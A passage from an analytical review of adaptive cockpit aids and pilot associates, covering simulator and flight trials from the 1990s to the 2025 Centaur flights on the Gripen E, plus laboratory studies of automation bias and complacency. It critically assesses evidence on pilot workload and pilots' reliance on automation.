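| Copilot alone | 20 | 70 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| Machine, with copilot's approval | 15 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The copilot keeps the task in the quiet minute, but in the busy minute the machine prepares the report and the copilot approves it. Full automation gives the lowest workload in both cases but is never chosen, because the crew dislikes it. The manager allocated only tasks that had not yet started, which reduced the risk of taking a half-finished job away from someone.

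The real scoring also counted unmet information needs, departures from what pilots expected and changes that made the displays less stable. Miller's team decided against designing a completely new layout for each situation, because military cockpits follow strict conventions that make them easier to learn. Instead, the manager chose among familiar pages for each crew member's three screens, added or removed map symbols, adjusted the map's position and scale, and moved pop-up windows that covered something important.

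On the way to the target, for example, the map covers a wide area and shows the route. When an enemy appears, the manager zooms in, removes most of the navigation symbols and shows where the enemy can see and shoot. If the crew decides to attack, a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page. One window lists nine scores for a recommended firing position, and the manager places it where it won't hide the enemy, if possible.

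These changes help only if the manager has estimated the crew's intentions correctly. A crew that has decided to fly past the enemy still needs the route the manager has just removed. The designers therefore gave each pilot four small buttons with text displays, which showed the current phase of the mission and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot could press a button to replace a wrong estimate. This seems a sensible compromise between asking the crew for their intentions and estimating them without showing the result, because pilots have to act only when an estimate is wrong, although they have to notice the mistake.

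The simulation that Miller reports tested only part of this design. Intent estimation covered only "actions on contact," and the team ran out of time and money before it could include task allocation.

### Error or change of plan: CAMA's method

The Pilot's Associate searched for a plan that would explain the pilot's actions. CAMA instead started with a description of what the pilot ought to do and checked for departures from it. Lenz and Onken write that this description came from two models of the pilot, a normative one based on handbooks and air traffic regulations and an adaptive one based on the individual pilot's habits.

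When the pilot departed from the expected behaviour, CAMA used the mission's goals and the flight plan to classify the departure as an error or an intentional change. It warned the crew of errors and proposed corrections. If the change was intentional, CAMA updated its own plan to match, so the crew did not have to report it. For example, if a transport crew turned left around a thunderstorm, CAMA could treat the turn as intentional because it served the goal of safety, and recalculate the route. If the aircraft drifted 300 feet below its assigned altitude for no apparent purpose, CAMA could warn the crew.

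Comparing a pilot's actions with a handbook may catch errors that a plan-goal graph would miss. A pilot who descends too low during an approach is still trying to land, so the action fits an active plan, but it breaks the rules for the approach. The advantage is greatest in ordinary air traffic, where detailed rules exist, and smaller in the tactical part of a mission, where crews often have good reasons to deviate from the plan.

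Evidence suggests that such departures are normal. In Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop, René Amalberti and Gilles Champigneux report on four years of studies of French military pilots flying fast, low-level missions. The pilots never flew the plan exactly as they had prepared it. Some expected to speed up past an enemy radar, so they slowed down beforehand to reach the target on time. A program that checked only the timetable would have classified the slowdown as an error.

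If CAMA mistakes a deliberate action for an error, the crew gets an unnecessary warning and can ignore it. When it instead accepts an error as deliberate, it adjusts its plan to fit the error and gives no warning. A crew that turned into the wrong valley might then receive a recalculated route through it. Designers can make this less likely by requiring more evidence before CAMA accepts a change of intention, but the crew will then get more false warnings. Lenz and Onken outline the classifier but don't give the rule it uses to separate errors from changes of intention.

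### Missing plans

Rouse and Hammer tested the knowledge behind the Pilot's Associate's displays by replaying a recorded 37-minute mission to a retired Air Force pilot who knew the system well. He pointed out whatever looked wrong, and they traced the causes, finding 22 problems. The knowledge base contained more than 500 information requirements, each with five to ten parameters, but only one problem came from a wrong value. Many of the others arose because the designers had left something out.

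The associate could not represent, for example, a pilot's need to know where certain friendly aircraft were or to see parts of the route ahead. It switched the display to a side view for every missile evasion, whether the missile came from the ground or from high altitude. A test with one pilot and one mission cannot show how often such problems would occur, but it does show that a large expert system can be brittle in the same way as smaller ones, doing nearly everything its designers planned and still leaving out things that a pilot needs.

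Missing plans are a more serious problem for intent estimation than missing displays. At the AGARD meeting, an audience member asked what the associate would do about creative pilots. The speaker replied that when the computer could not follow the pilot's actions, it should continue to help where it could and otherwise not intervene until it had caught up. This is good advice when the program finds no explanation for an action, but a new tactic may also look like an old one. If a pilot turns away to lure an enemy into a trap, the graph may contain only "retreat", and the search will return that wrong answer without any indication of an error.

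### Ambiguous actions

Even a complete graph would leave some actions unclear. When a pilot lowers the landing gear for a second time, the action belongs to a normal landing if the gear locks and to another round of cycling if it does not. The gear takes a few seconds to lock, so the correct interpretation is not determined until after the action. Rouse and Hammer suggested deleting one of the links so that the program would always interpret lowering the gear as part of a landing, although this would not give it any more information.

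The associate also has difficulty telling when a plan has ended. Exclusion links remove an old plan when the pilot starts an incompatible one, but a pilot may stop pursuing a plan without starting another. In the flare example, the pilot might fly straight for ten seconds because the missile has missed, or because the pilot is looking for it before turning again. An associate that misjudges this may bring back the route display too early, removing the threat picture while the pilot still needs it, or too late, when the pilot is already trying to get back on course.

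### Hand-built knowledge

Engineers wrote the plans and links by hand after interviewing pilots, whose answers depended on how the engineers phrased the questions. In an example from Rouse and Hammer, an engineer asks a pilot at what range the display should report that one radar contact is actually two. The pilot will probably name a range, although the right answer depends on who is attacking whom. The engineers later restructured much of this knowledge to make the programs work. They rarely checked the changes with the pilots and often kept no record of the pilots' original comments.

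Keith Levi and colleagues at Honeywell told the Wright Laboratory workshop that different engineers would write the same tactical plan differently, and that the same engineer might write it differently on another day. In one plan, an engineer left out the parameter that identified the radar track. The omission caused a fault in their simulator that went undetected for a long time.

Levi's team tried to have a computer produce the plans. Their program observed a pilot in a simulator flying at right angles to the line from a missile site to make the site's radar lose track of the aircraft. The program used general rules about aircraft and radars to explain why the manoeuvre worked, and from this single example it derived a reusable plan that included the parameter the engineer had forgotten. But people still had to write the general rules, the program could not yet put its plans into the tactics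 planner's exact format, and the team did not know whether the method would work for a full set of tactics.

Amalberti and Champigneux pointed out that what engineers learn from pilots would not stay correct. Opponents keep inventing new tactics, and a new cockpit aid changes how pilots work. Engineers who interview pilots before the aid exists therefore record methods that the pilots may abandon once they start using it.

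## Trials with military pilots

Engineers have to put pilots in a cockpit with a working aid to find out how they will use it. Several teams have done this since the late 1990s, mostly in simulators. Few also had the same pilots fly without the aid, the comparison needed to tell whether it reduced their workload.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in a simulator

The most informative trial took place in February and March 1998 in Boeing's simulator at Mesa, Arizona. Miller, who worked on the associate's interface at Honeywell, reports that four crews of two pilots took part. Over two weeks, the pilots averaged 13.9 hours of classroom teaching and 10.8 hours of simulator practice.

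Each crew then flew 14 scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes, designed to exercise particular functions, and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. Boeing made the full missions realistic by having people play the headquarters, the artillery and up to three wingmen, sending new orders during the flight, and letting the crews choose their own tactics.

The crews had advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment on every flight. On half of the flights they also had the associate, which merged the sensor reports, assessed the situation, suggested plans and rearranged the displays. Because the other equipment stayed the same, this trial is more useful for judging an associate than the one by Heers and Casper, who changed the equipment. The missions were equally complex in both conditions. Each crew flew two full missions in one condition and then two in the other, and the order differed between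 crews so that practice would not favour either condition.

The average NASA-TLX workload score was 57 with the equipment alone and 46 with the associate. Mental demand fell significantly, and the table shows the other five scales.

| NASA-TLX scale | Equipment alone | Equipment and associate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 54 | 40 | Yes |
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 | Yes |
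| Effort | 63 | 49 | Yes |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 | No |
| Performance | 35 | 42 | No |

For the overall score, Miller reports F(1,6) = 11.524, p < .05. F is large when the average change is large relative to how much the change varied from pilot to pilot. If the associate made no difference, chance would produce a value at least this high about 1.5 times in 100. The same figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 19 points for the reduction. The associate probably lowered the pilots' workload, but the effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very large.

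The pilots did not rate their own performance significantly differently with the associate. Their scores on the standard questionnaire, where higher means worse, changed by seven points, which could easily be chance with eight pilots. Miller suggests that the pilots judged themselves against what they should have achieved with the cockpit they had, in which case a better cockpit would also have raised their standards. On a separate five-point scale, they rated themselves more than half a point more effective with the associate, averaged over four kinds of mission task. It is hard to know which result to believe, and neither measures what the crews achieved.

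### Overrides and false alarms

Before the trial, Miller's team set a pass mark of 3.5 out of 5 for four of the display functions: choosing pages, choosing map symbols, placing pop-up windows, and moving and scaling the map. Three of the four passed. On average, the pilots said they overrode or corrected these functions between "seldom" and "now and then". They had the least trouble with the choice of symbols.

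The pilots also rated how well the associate recognised that they had started "actions on contact" after meeting an unexpected enemy. They gave it 4.15 out of 5, where 4 meant that it "frequently" activated the task when it should. Their average rating for false alarms, when the associate activated the task although the crew meant to fly past the enemy, was 2.40, between "seldom" (2) and "now and then" (3).

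These ratings depend on the pilots' memory and on what each pilot meant by "seldom". One false alarm in 20 encounters might seem rare to one pilot and frequent to another, and a rating might also depend on whether the false alarm came at a bad moment. The simulator's records could have supplied a count. Miller's team planned to make the associate better at recognising a deliberate attack, so the false alarms were common enough to be worth fixing.

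Pilots rate the whole task on NASA-TLX, so a pilot who had to bring back a missing page would presumably include that effort in the score. The 11-point reduction in workload therefore already accounts for the effort crews spent dealing with the associate's errors.

The four buttons for checking and correcting the associate's estimates scored between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness, although some pilots complained that they had not had enough training with them. The crews could switch off any display function before or during a full mission, but all eight pilots left every function on.

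Miller took this as a sign of trust, but pilots who had come to Mesa to evaluate an associate may have felt that they ought to use it. The option to switch it off may have mattered even though nobody used it. In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, a review of 25 years of such systems, Miller and Dorneich (2006) wrote that operators were often unwilling to use one in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override it. They also found that users' first ideas about how they wanted to work with an associate often changed after even a fairly short time with a real one, which is a good reason to distrust interviews about an aid that nobody has flown with.

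### How much the 1998 result can support

The trial had only eight pilots and may have produced fewer than eight independent results. The two pilots in each helicopter flew every mission together, so if a crew happened to have an easy flight with the associate, both pilots would probably report a lower workload. The calculation of chance above treats their answers as independent.

The people who reported the result had also helped build the system, and Miller's co-author worked at Boeing, the main contractor. Nothing suggests that they misreported anything, and they disclosed the false alarms and the complaints. But the pilots knew when the associate was on and could guess what its developers hoped to hear. That knowledge can bias questionnaire answers more easily than a record of hits and losses.

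The associate in the simulator was also incomplete, since it estimated intent for only one task and could not shift tasks between the pilots and the machine. The trial therefore supports the claim that a set of cooperating aids can lower workload, but it provides little evidence about adaptive automation as Rouse had proposed it.

It is unclear which aids produced the benefits, because switching on the associate added sensor fusion, two kinds of situation assessment, six planners and the interface all at once. A route planner that saved the copilot five minutes with a map might have accounted for much of the reduction in workload, with the rearrangement of screens adding little. Miller acknowledged that the interface could not be credited with all of the benefits. To separate the effects, Boeing would have had to test more conditions, such as the planners with an ordinary display, and would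 have needed more than eight pilots.

The crews also had little time to develop bad habits. If half of the scenarios used the associate, each crew flew with it for between four and nine hours in the tests, on top of training. Bainbridge worried about skills fading over months or years, and a two-week visit to a simulator is too short to test this.

### The missing performance figures

A workload score is most useful alongside a measure of crew performance, because pilots who feel less busy may be doing the same job more easily or may have stopped noticing things. In the Mesa missions, the obvious performance measures would be how often the enemy shot the helicopter down, how many targets the crew found and how long they took to report them. Miller wrote that the quantitative performance data were still being analysed and would appear in a later paper.

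Boeing also published two conference papers. Benes and Robertson presented the 12-page *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation* at the 55th annual forum of the American Helicopter Society. Robertson described the flying in the 15-page *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System* at the next forum, in May 2000. Neither paper seems to have supplied a figure that later researchers quoted. Miller and Dorneich cite Robertson only to show that the flights took place. They cite a 1999 article by Miller and his Boeing co-author for their claim that associates have improved performance as well as reducing workload.

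Performance figures from such a trial might disappoint for a technical reason, described in a later Army and NASA study of helicopter pilots (Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues, *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management*; this is a different Miller). In a long, realistic simulation, each pilot flies at a different speed and height and meets the threats from a different direction. These differences add so much noise to an average over the whole flight that the effect under study often fails to reach significance. The Mesa crews chose their own tactics in missions of more than an hour, which made the trial realistic but also made it harder to compare one crew's results with another's.

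### The Apache flights

The associate first flew in October 1998, in a modified Apache Longbow. FlightGlobal reported that the early flights tested how the special cockpit worked with the helicopter, in forward, sideways and rearward flight at up to 155 knots. The trials also tested the cockpit's voice commands and new digital flight-control system.

The Army showed the helicopter to journalists and officials at its Yuma test range in July 1999. Boeing (1999) said at the time that the helicopter had logged more than 90 flight hours and would fly about 50 more. In a second release that October, Boeing (1999) reported more than 91 successful sorties in two months of testing at Yuma, and more than 44 demonstration flights in July and August.

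An associate that works with a simulator's tidy data may fail when real sensors deliver late or conflicting data or lose a target, so simulator trials could not show that it would work in an aircraft. The flights showed that engineers could install and run the system in an attack helicopter, a stage the Air Force's Pilot's Associate had never reached. But neither release gives a workload score, a comparison with an ordinary Apache or a count of the associate's mistakes. The programme manager's statement that it let the pilot concentrate more on the battle is a sales claim, though the simulator results make it plausible.

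The Army and Boeing believed the system was ready to move to operational aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Apache Tests Power*. Boeing was more cautious in its own July release, saying the technology needed additional tests before fielding.

### CAMA: trials without a comparison

German researchers tested CAMA, their assistant for transport crews, at about the same time. Lenz and Onken describe simulator tests in Munich in November 1997 and May 1998, with ten German Air Force transport pilots. Each pilot flew a full mission three times, taking off and crossing controlled airspace, flying low over hostile territory to a drop zone, and returning home.

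The researchers tried hard to keep the pilots busy. In the first part of the flight, they added bad weather, crossing traffic, landing sites that opened and closed, and new instructions from air traffic control. Over hostile territory, missile sites changed, and the pilots received a new exit corridor and a new destination. Lenz and Onken write that the pilots needed little time to learn the system.

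The pilots rated CAMA on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). The questions covered whether they understood its actions, whether it made them aware of their own errors, and whether its behaviour was pleasant, appropriate and suitably restrained. The pilots also said CAMA increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the probability of survival.

Lenz and Onken describe no flights without CAMA, so the last three answers are predictions rather than findings. The pilots had to imagine the unaided mission, and they had never flown that route without help. Suppose that eight of the ten pilots got past every missile site. CAMA helped if fewer would have done so unaided, and did harm if more would have. Repeating the mission three times does not solve the problem, because pilots who know what is coming should do better on the third attempt whether or not the assistant helps.

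A trial of this kind is still worth running because it can show that the software copes with a whole mission and that pilots can understand its proposals without long training. It is especially good at finding faults. If one pilot misreads a warning and turns towards a missile site, the designers have learned something important without needing a second group of pilots to confirm it. Pilots' dislike would also have been informative, since they are unlikely to use an assistant they can't stand. But such a trial can't prove that the software has a benefit or measure how large it is.

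Besides gathering opinions, the project used an eye tracker and a data recorder in the simulator tests, and Flemisch and Onken analysed the results to look for usability problems. An eye tracker can show that a pilot never looked at a proposal, or spent several seconds searching a crowded map for a symbol, which the pilot might not remember afterwards. It is less good at showing whether the pilot understood what was displayed. The researchers would again have needed recordings from flights without CAMA to show that it reduced workload.

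In March 2000, transport pilots flew with CAMA in ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German aerospace centre DLR. The flights included instrument flying and low-level segments, and the team recorded CAMA's internal states and sensor data so it could replay them in the simulator. Lenz and Onken call the tests successful and say more were planned for November. As with the Apache, this is good evidence that the assistant could work in the air, but it does little to show how much it helped.

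### Sensing workload in the Cognitive Cockpit

Both associates inferred what the crew was doing mainly from events and the pilots' actions. In the late 1990s, the British defence research company QinetiQ began work on the Cognitive Cockpit, which would also measure the pilot's mental state. *Empathetic Avionics* (Adams, 2005) describes it as a simulator based on the F-16 that QinetiQ built for the UK Ministry of Defence.

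The software estimated workload from measures that included the pilot's control movements and an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. It had six levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. While planning the mission, pilots chose which levels they would accept. As workload rose in flight, higher levels were activated, and the system could then turn on the targeting pod, operate the defensive aids or set the master arm switch, which makes the weapons ready to fire.

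The pilot's choice at the briefing only partly answers the objection that a machine should not take control without permission, because the pilot can't foresee every moment when the defences might start automatically. Miller and Dorneich note that the Cognitive Cockpit also let pilots tell the system their plans during the flight, for example that they did not intend to attack and wanted no help doing so.

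Six pilots flew six air-to-ground missions each. Blair Dickson, QinetiQ's principal investigator, said that the automation seemed to have improved survivability but that more trials were needed to confirm this. Survival is a better measure than a questionnaire because it is what the pilots and the air force care about most, but it is also a coarse measure, so Dickson was right to be cautious with only 36 results. If the automation raised survival from, say, 24 missions in 36 to 29, the difference could still be luck.

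The equipment was far from ready for squadron use. Adams quotes a US Navy training officer who objected that most of the sensors were expensive and needed gel and a lot of preparation. Richard Edwards of Boeing complained that many sensors could only show whether there was a problem, when a useful one would give warning before the pilot reached the danger zone. He said he would be amazed to see the technology in complex operational displays within ten years.

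### Whether the help needs to come at the right moment

When a trial compares an ordinary cockpit with one that monitors the pilot, any benefit could come from the automation itself or from the computer turning it on when the pilot is struggling. If the timing makes no difference, pilots don't need to wear electrodes to get the benefit.

Adams describes an experiment in which the US Navy planned to run up to eight people through simulated attacks. In each attack, they had ten minutes to find and destroy up to four tanks while avoiding missiles. Each person flew four missions with decision support and four equally difficult ones without it. The Navy aimed to improve targeting by 50 per cent and halve friendly fire. Before the experiment was complete, its laboratory had recorded a 200 per cent increase in targeting and no friendly fire.

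Tripling the number of targets is a large effect, but it could mean going from one tank to three, and early results from a few people often shrink. The participants wore sensors for the brain, heart and eyes, but the support came at random times during the assisted missions, regardless of what the sensors recorded. If the result held up, it would show that the support was useful, but it would not be evidence that sensor readings can determine when to provide it. It might even suggest that the timing mattered little.

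*Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces* (Bennett, 1997) reports a preliminary Air Force experiment in which people flew a precise low-level route with ordinary controls and displays, with advanced ones, or with an interface that alternated between the two. The advanced version had a redesigned display and a stick that used force to indicate the best path. People followed the path more accurately with the advanced and alternating interfaces than with the ordinary one, but there was no significant difference between the advanced and alternating interfaces.

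The advanced interface also made people worse at some of the timing. This drawback would not have shown up in accuracy scores, but judging by timing alone would have favored the old cockpit. The study found no difference between the two improved versions, but it was small and preliminary, so they may not be equally good. Still, the burden is on anyone proposing a more complicated adaptive system to show that it beats a well-designed fixed one.

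There may also be simpler ways to decide when a pilot needs help. Adams suggests that software could compare how fast a pilot is completing tasks with the best rate for that situation, and prompt the pilot about whatever is overdue. The CAMA researchers' interest in the most urgent neglected task is consistent with this approach. A late task is direct evidence of trouble, unlike a change in brain activity, which may only mean that the pilot is concentrating.

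In 2022, more than 20 years after QinetiQ put its first pilots in a sensing cockpit, researchers were still trying to find out which workload measures a future aid could rely on. In a simulation by Godfroy-Cooper and colleagues, five Army test pilots flew medical evacuation missions in poor visibility, with automated flight control on or off and obstacle warnings on or off. The pilots rated their workload both during and after the flight, and the team recorded brain, heart and eye data. Rating during the flight addresses a weakness of the Mesa trial, since Adams points out that pilots who fill in a questionnaire at the end remember the early part less clearly. The team reported that their obstacles and missile warnings changed workload as intended and that the ratings in flight were practical.

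### Automation that frees the pilot's hands

The Army's more recent flight tests have concentrated on simpler aids that do some of the flying. In the 1980s, *Advanced Helicopter Cockpit and Control Configurations* showed that automatic altitude hold could reduce the workload of a helicopter pilot flying alone. Later systems took over much more of the flying.

*Design and Flight Test of an Adaptive Vehicle Management System* (2016) describes flights in an Apache with cues the pilot could feel through the controls and help with flying manoeuvres and missions. It reports significant improvements in workload, performance and handling. *Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System* (2016) describes a Black Hawk that could find its way between obstacles, choose safe landing areas and avoid threats. The pilot selected how much of this help to use and could redirect the helicopter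 at any time.

Two years later, DARPA (2018) reported that a pilot had flown a helicopter with the agency's ALIAS automation, controlling it from a tablet he had first used three days earlier. The helicopter hovered motionless in adverse winds for several minutes. The programme manager, Graham Drozeski, said DARPA wanted "the pilot's eyes and mind on the fight rather than holding an altitude."

Three days of training is very little and compares well with the two weeks at Mesa, but hovering with a tablet is a much smaller task than fighting a battle with the help of an associate. The demonstration showed that the automation could hold the helicopter still. The next step was to test whether the pilot used the spare attention to fight better.

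Pilots can check a system that holds a helicopter's position more easily than one that gives tactical advice. They can see at once whether the helicopter is staying in place, and do not need to work out why the computer chose that position. If a system recommends a firing position, they may not discover what is wrong with it until the enemy fires.

### Centaur on the Gripen E

Unlike the associates, whose knowledge engineers wrote by hand, the newest aids learn through training. Centaur, an air-combat agent from the German company Helsing, uses reinforcement learning through self-play, in which a program fights simulated battles against versions of itself and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. Helsing (2025) announced that Centaur had flown on Saab's Gripen E fighter under a contract from the Swedish defence procurement agency.

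The three flights took place over the Baltic between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred the Gripen for combat with long-range missiles beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. Airframer reports that a safety pilot was on standby throughout. According to Defense News' *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025), Centaur avoided flight paths that could have become dangerous in a closer fight.

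Accounts differ on what Centaur flew against. Airframer describes the adversary as a second Gripen, while Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says that the first two tests were "via a simulator" and only the third was against a real Gripen D with a human pilot. Perhaps the Gripen E flew in all three tests but faced a simulated opponent in the first two. The difference matters because a simulated aircraft may behave much like the ones Centaur trained against, while a human pilot can do something new.

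On the third flight, the teams varied the speeds, angles and starting positions. SOFX's *AI powered combat capabilities tested on Saab Gripen jets* reports that they also cut communication links in some scenarios to see whether Centaur could respond independently, which it did. This is a sensible test for brittleness, but a few planned variations in one flight cover very little of what an enemy might try.

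Helsing's vice president for AI, Antoine Bordes, told reporters that the Centaur agent in the third flight had the equivalent of about 50 pilot years of flying, gained in only a few hours. This is an estimate of the quantity of experience. A human pilot with 50 years of experience would have met real weather, faulty equipment and surprising opponents, while Centaur trained only on what the simulator could produce. The speed of development is more impressive in practical terms. Saab's test pilot Marcus Wandt, quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*, said that the team went from defining the scenario to test flight in less than half a year. By comparison, work on the Pilot's Associate lasted at least five years and never got beyond the simulator.

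In an announcement reposted by ASDNews as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), Saab said that Centaur carried out complex manoeuvres on its own. The companies did not announce a workload comparison, so the flights do not show whether the pilot was less busy, or better informed, than a pilot flying the Gripen by hand. Janes reported that more tests would follow. Attacks on ground targets and enemy air defences were still at the planning stage, according to European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025).

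The flights also reversed the roles in most of the earlier trials. The associate at Mesa sorted information while the crew flew and fought, whereas Centaur flew the aircraft and the pilot fired when it advised. US researchers had already let learned agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. Having a computer fly leaves the pilot with a different kind of workload. A safety pilot who must keep watch, ready to take over at any moment, might score as high on mental demand as one who is flying. In squadron service, the benefit would depend on whether pilots trusted the agent enough to stop monitoring it.

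Centaur also has no chain of if-then rules to show a pilot who asks why it recommends a shot. The pilot could check the recommendation against the radar picture, but that takes time, and if the pilot fires without checking, their consent is only a formality. A useful trial would therefore include some bad recommendations to fire and record how often pilots fired anyway.

Other learned aids monitor the pilot rather than the enemy. MIT's Air-Guardian, a civil research system, tracks the pilot's eyes and helps when attention wavers. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* (June 2026) quotes a Forbes article that says the system reduced flight risk in tests, without giving figures. An assistant built on a language model would need a test like the one at Mesa, with the same pilots flying the same missions with and without it, and the test would have to count the time they spent listening to its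 answers as part of their workload.

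## Laboratory experiments on how people use automated advice

Researchers can test whether a pilot would fire on a bad recommendation only by giving the pilot one. Trials of new cockpit aids seldom include bad recommendations, because the developers mainly want to know whether the aid works. In a laboratory, researchers can make an aid fail at moments they choose and count how many people notice.

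Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid without checking other evidence. Following the aid's bad advice is an error of commission, and overlooking an event it did not report is an error of omission. Complacency means checking a machine too rarely because it has seemed to work well. People who are "out of the loop" have lost track of events while a machine did the work, so they are slow or clumsy when they have to take over.

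### A poor route past a storm

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan four flights that had run into bad weather. Every pilot had a computer that displayed the weather and calculated time and fuel. Ten pilots had to sketch each new route point by point. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. For the last ten, the computer immediately proposed a route, and they could still sketch or request others.

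The computer treated weather forecasts as certain. This did no harm on the first two flights. On the third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, its top recommendation was a route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge.

| Pilots out of ten who… | Sketching only | Computer route on request | Computer route at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1: took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
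| Flight 1: worked out more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Flight 2: took the faster northern route | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Flight 3: took the poor route between the storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The computer clearly helped on the second flight. The pilots who sketched a southern route met headwinds, used about 3 per cent more fuel and arrived about eight minutes later. Three pilots in the sketching group had not looked at the wind display. On the third flight, one pilot's sketched route went all the way round the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route.

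The best-known result concerns the poor route on the third flight. Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten. If the design made no difference, five poor choices would still split at least this unevenly between the two groups about 30 times in 100. The count of three for the middle group is also doubtful. In *Enroute Flight Planning*, an interim report on the first 27 pilots, Smith and McCoy (1991) counted none out of nine in that group. Adding one more pilot could not have brought the total to three, so the researchers must have reclassified some of the choices.

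The first flight provides stronger evidence that the design changed how pilots thought, because the differences were statistically significant and the pilots were thinking aloud. To sketch a route, a pilot had to choose the next leg on an enlarged map, which showed how close the leg passed to the forecast storm. Six of the ten who sketched routes stayed further north and talked about what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of those who received a finished route looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it.

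On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots who received an immediate proposal still worked out routes on both sides of the weather. Several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then returned to the computer's route without examining it as critically. In the debriefing, the four who had chosen the computer's route judged it a very poor choice, so they already had the knowledge they needed to reject it.

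*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports results from 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. It concludes that a recommendation early in a person's own evaluation affects how they assess the situation as well as which option they pick. This weakens the usual safeguard for decision aids, which is that the pilot makes the final decision. The safeguard works best if the pilot judges independently of the advice, and a pilot who has already seen the advice may no longer be able to do so.

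### Following the aid against the gauges

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied automation bias for NASA in the 1990s. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

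The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures for the two kinds of aid failure follow from Skitka's totals.

| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid did not report | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid gained the students about 11 correct responses and lost them about six. It was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of the last 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others. In a cockpit it easily could, because an aid is most likely to fail in situations its designers did not foresee, and some of those are dangerous. The scoring complicates the comparison slightly, because any button press counted as noticing on the six unreported events. This may be why students without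 the aid did better on those events than on the ordinary ones.

Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They seem to have followed the aid because checking took effort. Excessive faith in it does not explain the errors, since on average the students thought about 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when 94 per cent were. Those who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

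Students with and without the aid gave similar ratings of difficulty and effort. The aid also did not significantly improve their tracking, so any attention it saved did not go into better flying.

Pilots also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft in flights that included automation failures. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there. A pilot who shut down an engine because of a false warning might sincerely report seeing its temperature rise. Trials that rely on debriefings, as some of the associate trials did, could therefore miss cases where pilots followed advice without checking it.

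### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Bainbridge had argued that people are bad at monitoring automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this with 40 people in two experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). A Navy report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment.

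In one experiment, 24 adults tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. For some people the computer always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught nine. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable, that they had to catch the faults it missed, and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks.

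The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the next eleven ten-minute blocks. People whose computer varied were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, far more than those whose computer was constant. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant group improved but never reached the other group's level.

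When the computer's reliability was constant, whether it was good or poor made no significant difference to how well people found the faults it missed. People with the good computer had only two faults to find in ten minutes, so they might reasonably have paid the gauges little attention. Inattention is harder to justify for people with the poor one, who had seven to find and still did badly. The researchers attributed the result to people forming an early opinion of a consistent machine and then not revising it.

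Complacency also depended on whether people had other work to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. This is a problem for cockpit aids, because air forces buy them for pilots who already have too much to do.

Both levels of reliability were far below what an air force would accept. Later experiments used more realistic levels, with only one failure for participants to detect over three sessions. Participants monitored the system poorly and got worse as they gained experience with it.

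The Navy report has more reassuring results on what happens when people take a task back. In another experiment, 18 people worked for ten minutes by hand, ten with one of three tasks automated and ten by hand again, and repeated this four times. Six others worked by hand throughout. Automating one task often improved performance on the others, with no lasting loss when the person took it back. However, people noticed only between a quarter and a half of the small irregularities in the automated task, so they were only partly following it, even though they kept the skill to do it. Ten minutes of automation is also too short for skills to fade.

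The benefit of automation shrank with practice. This matters for trials such as the one at Mesa, where crews had about two weeks with the equipment, because some of the help an aid gives in its first hours might disappear once pilots become good at the task without it.

### Showing the situation or giving an order

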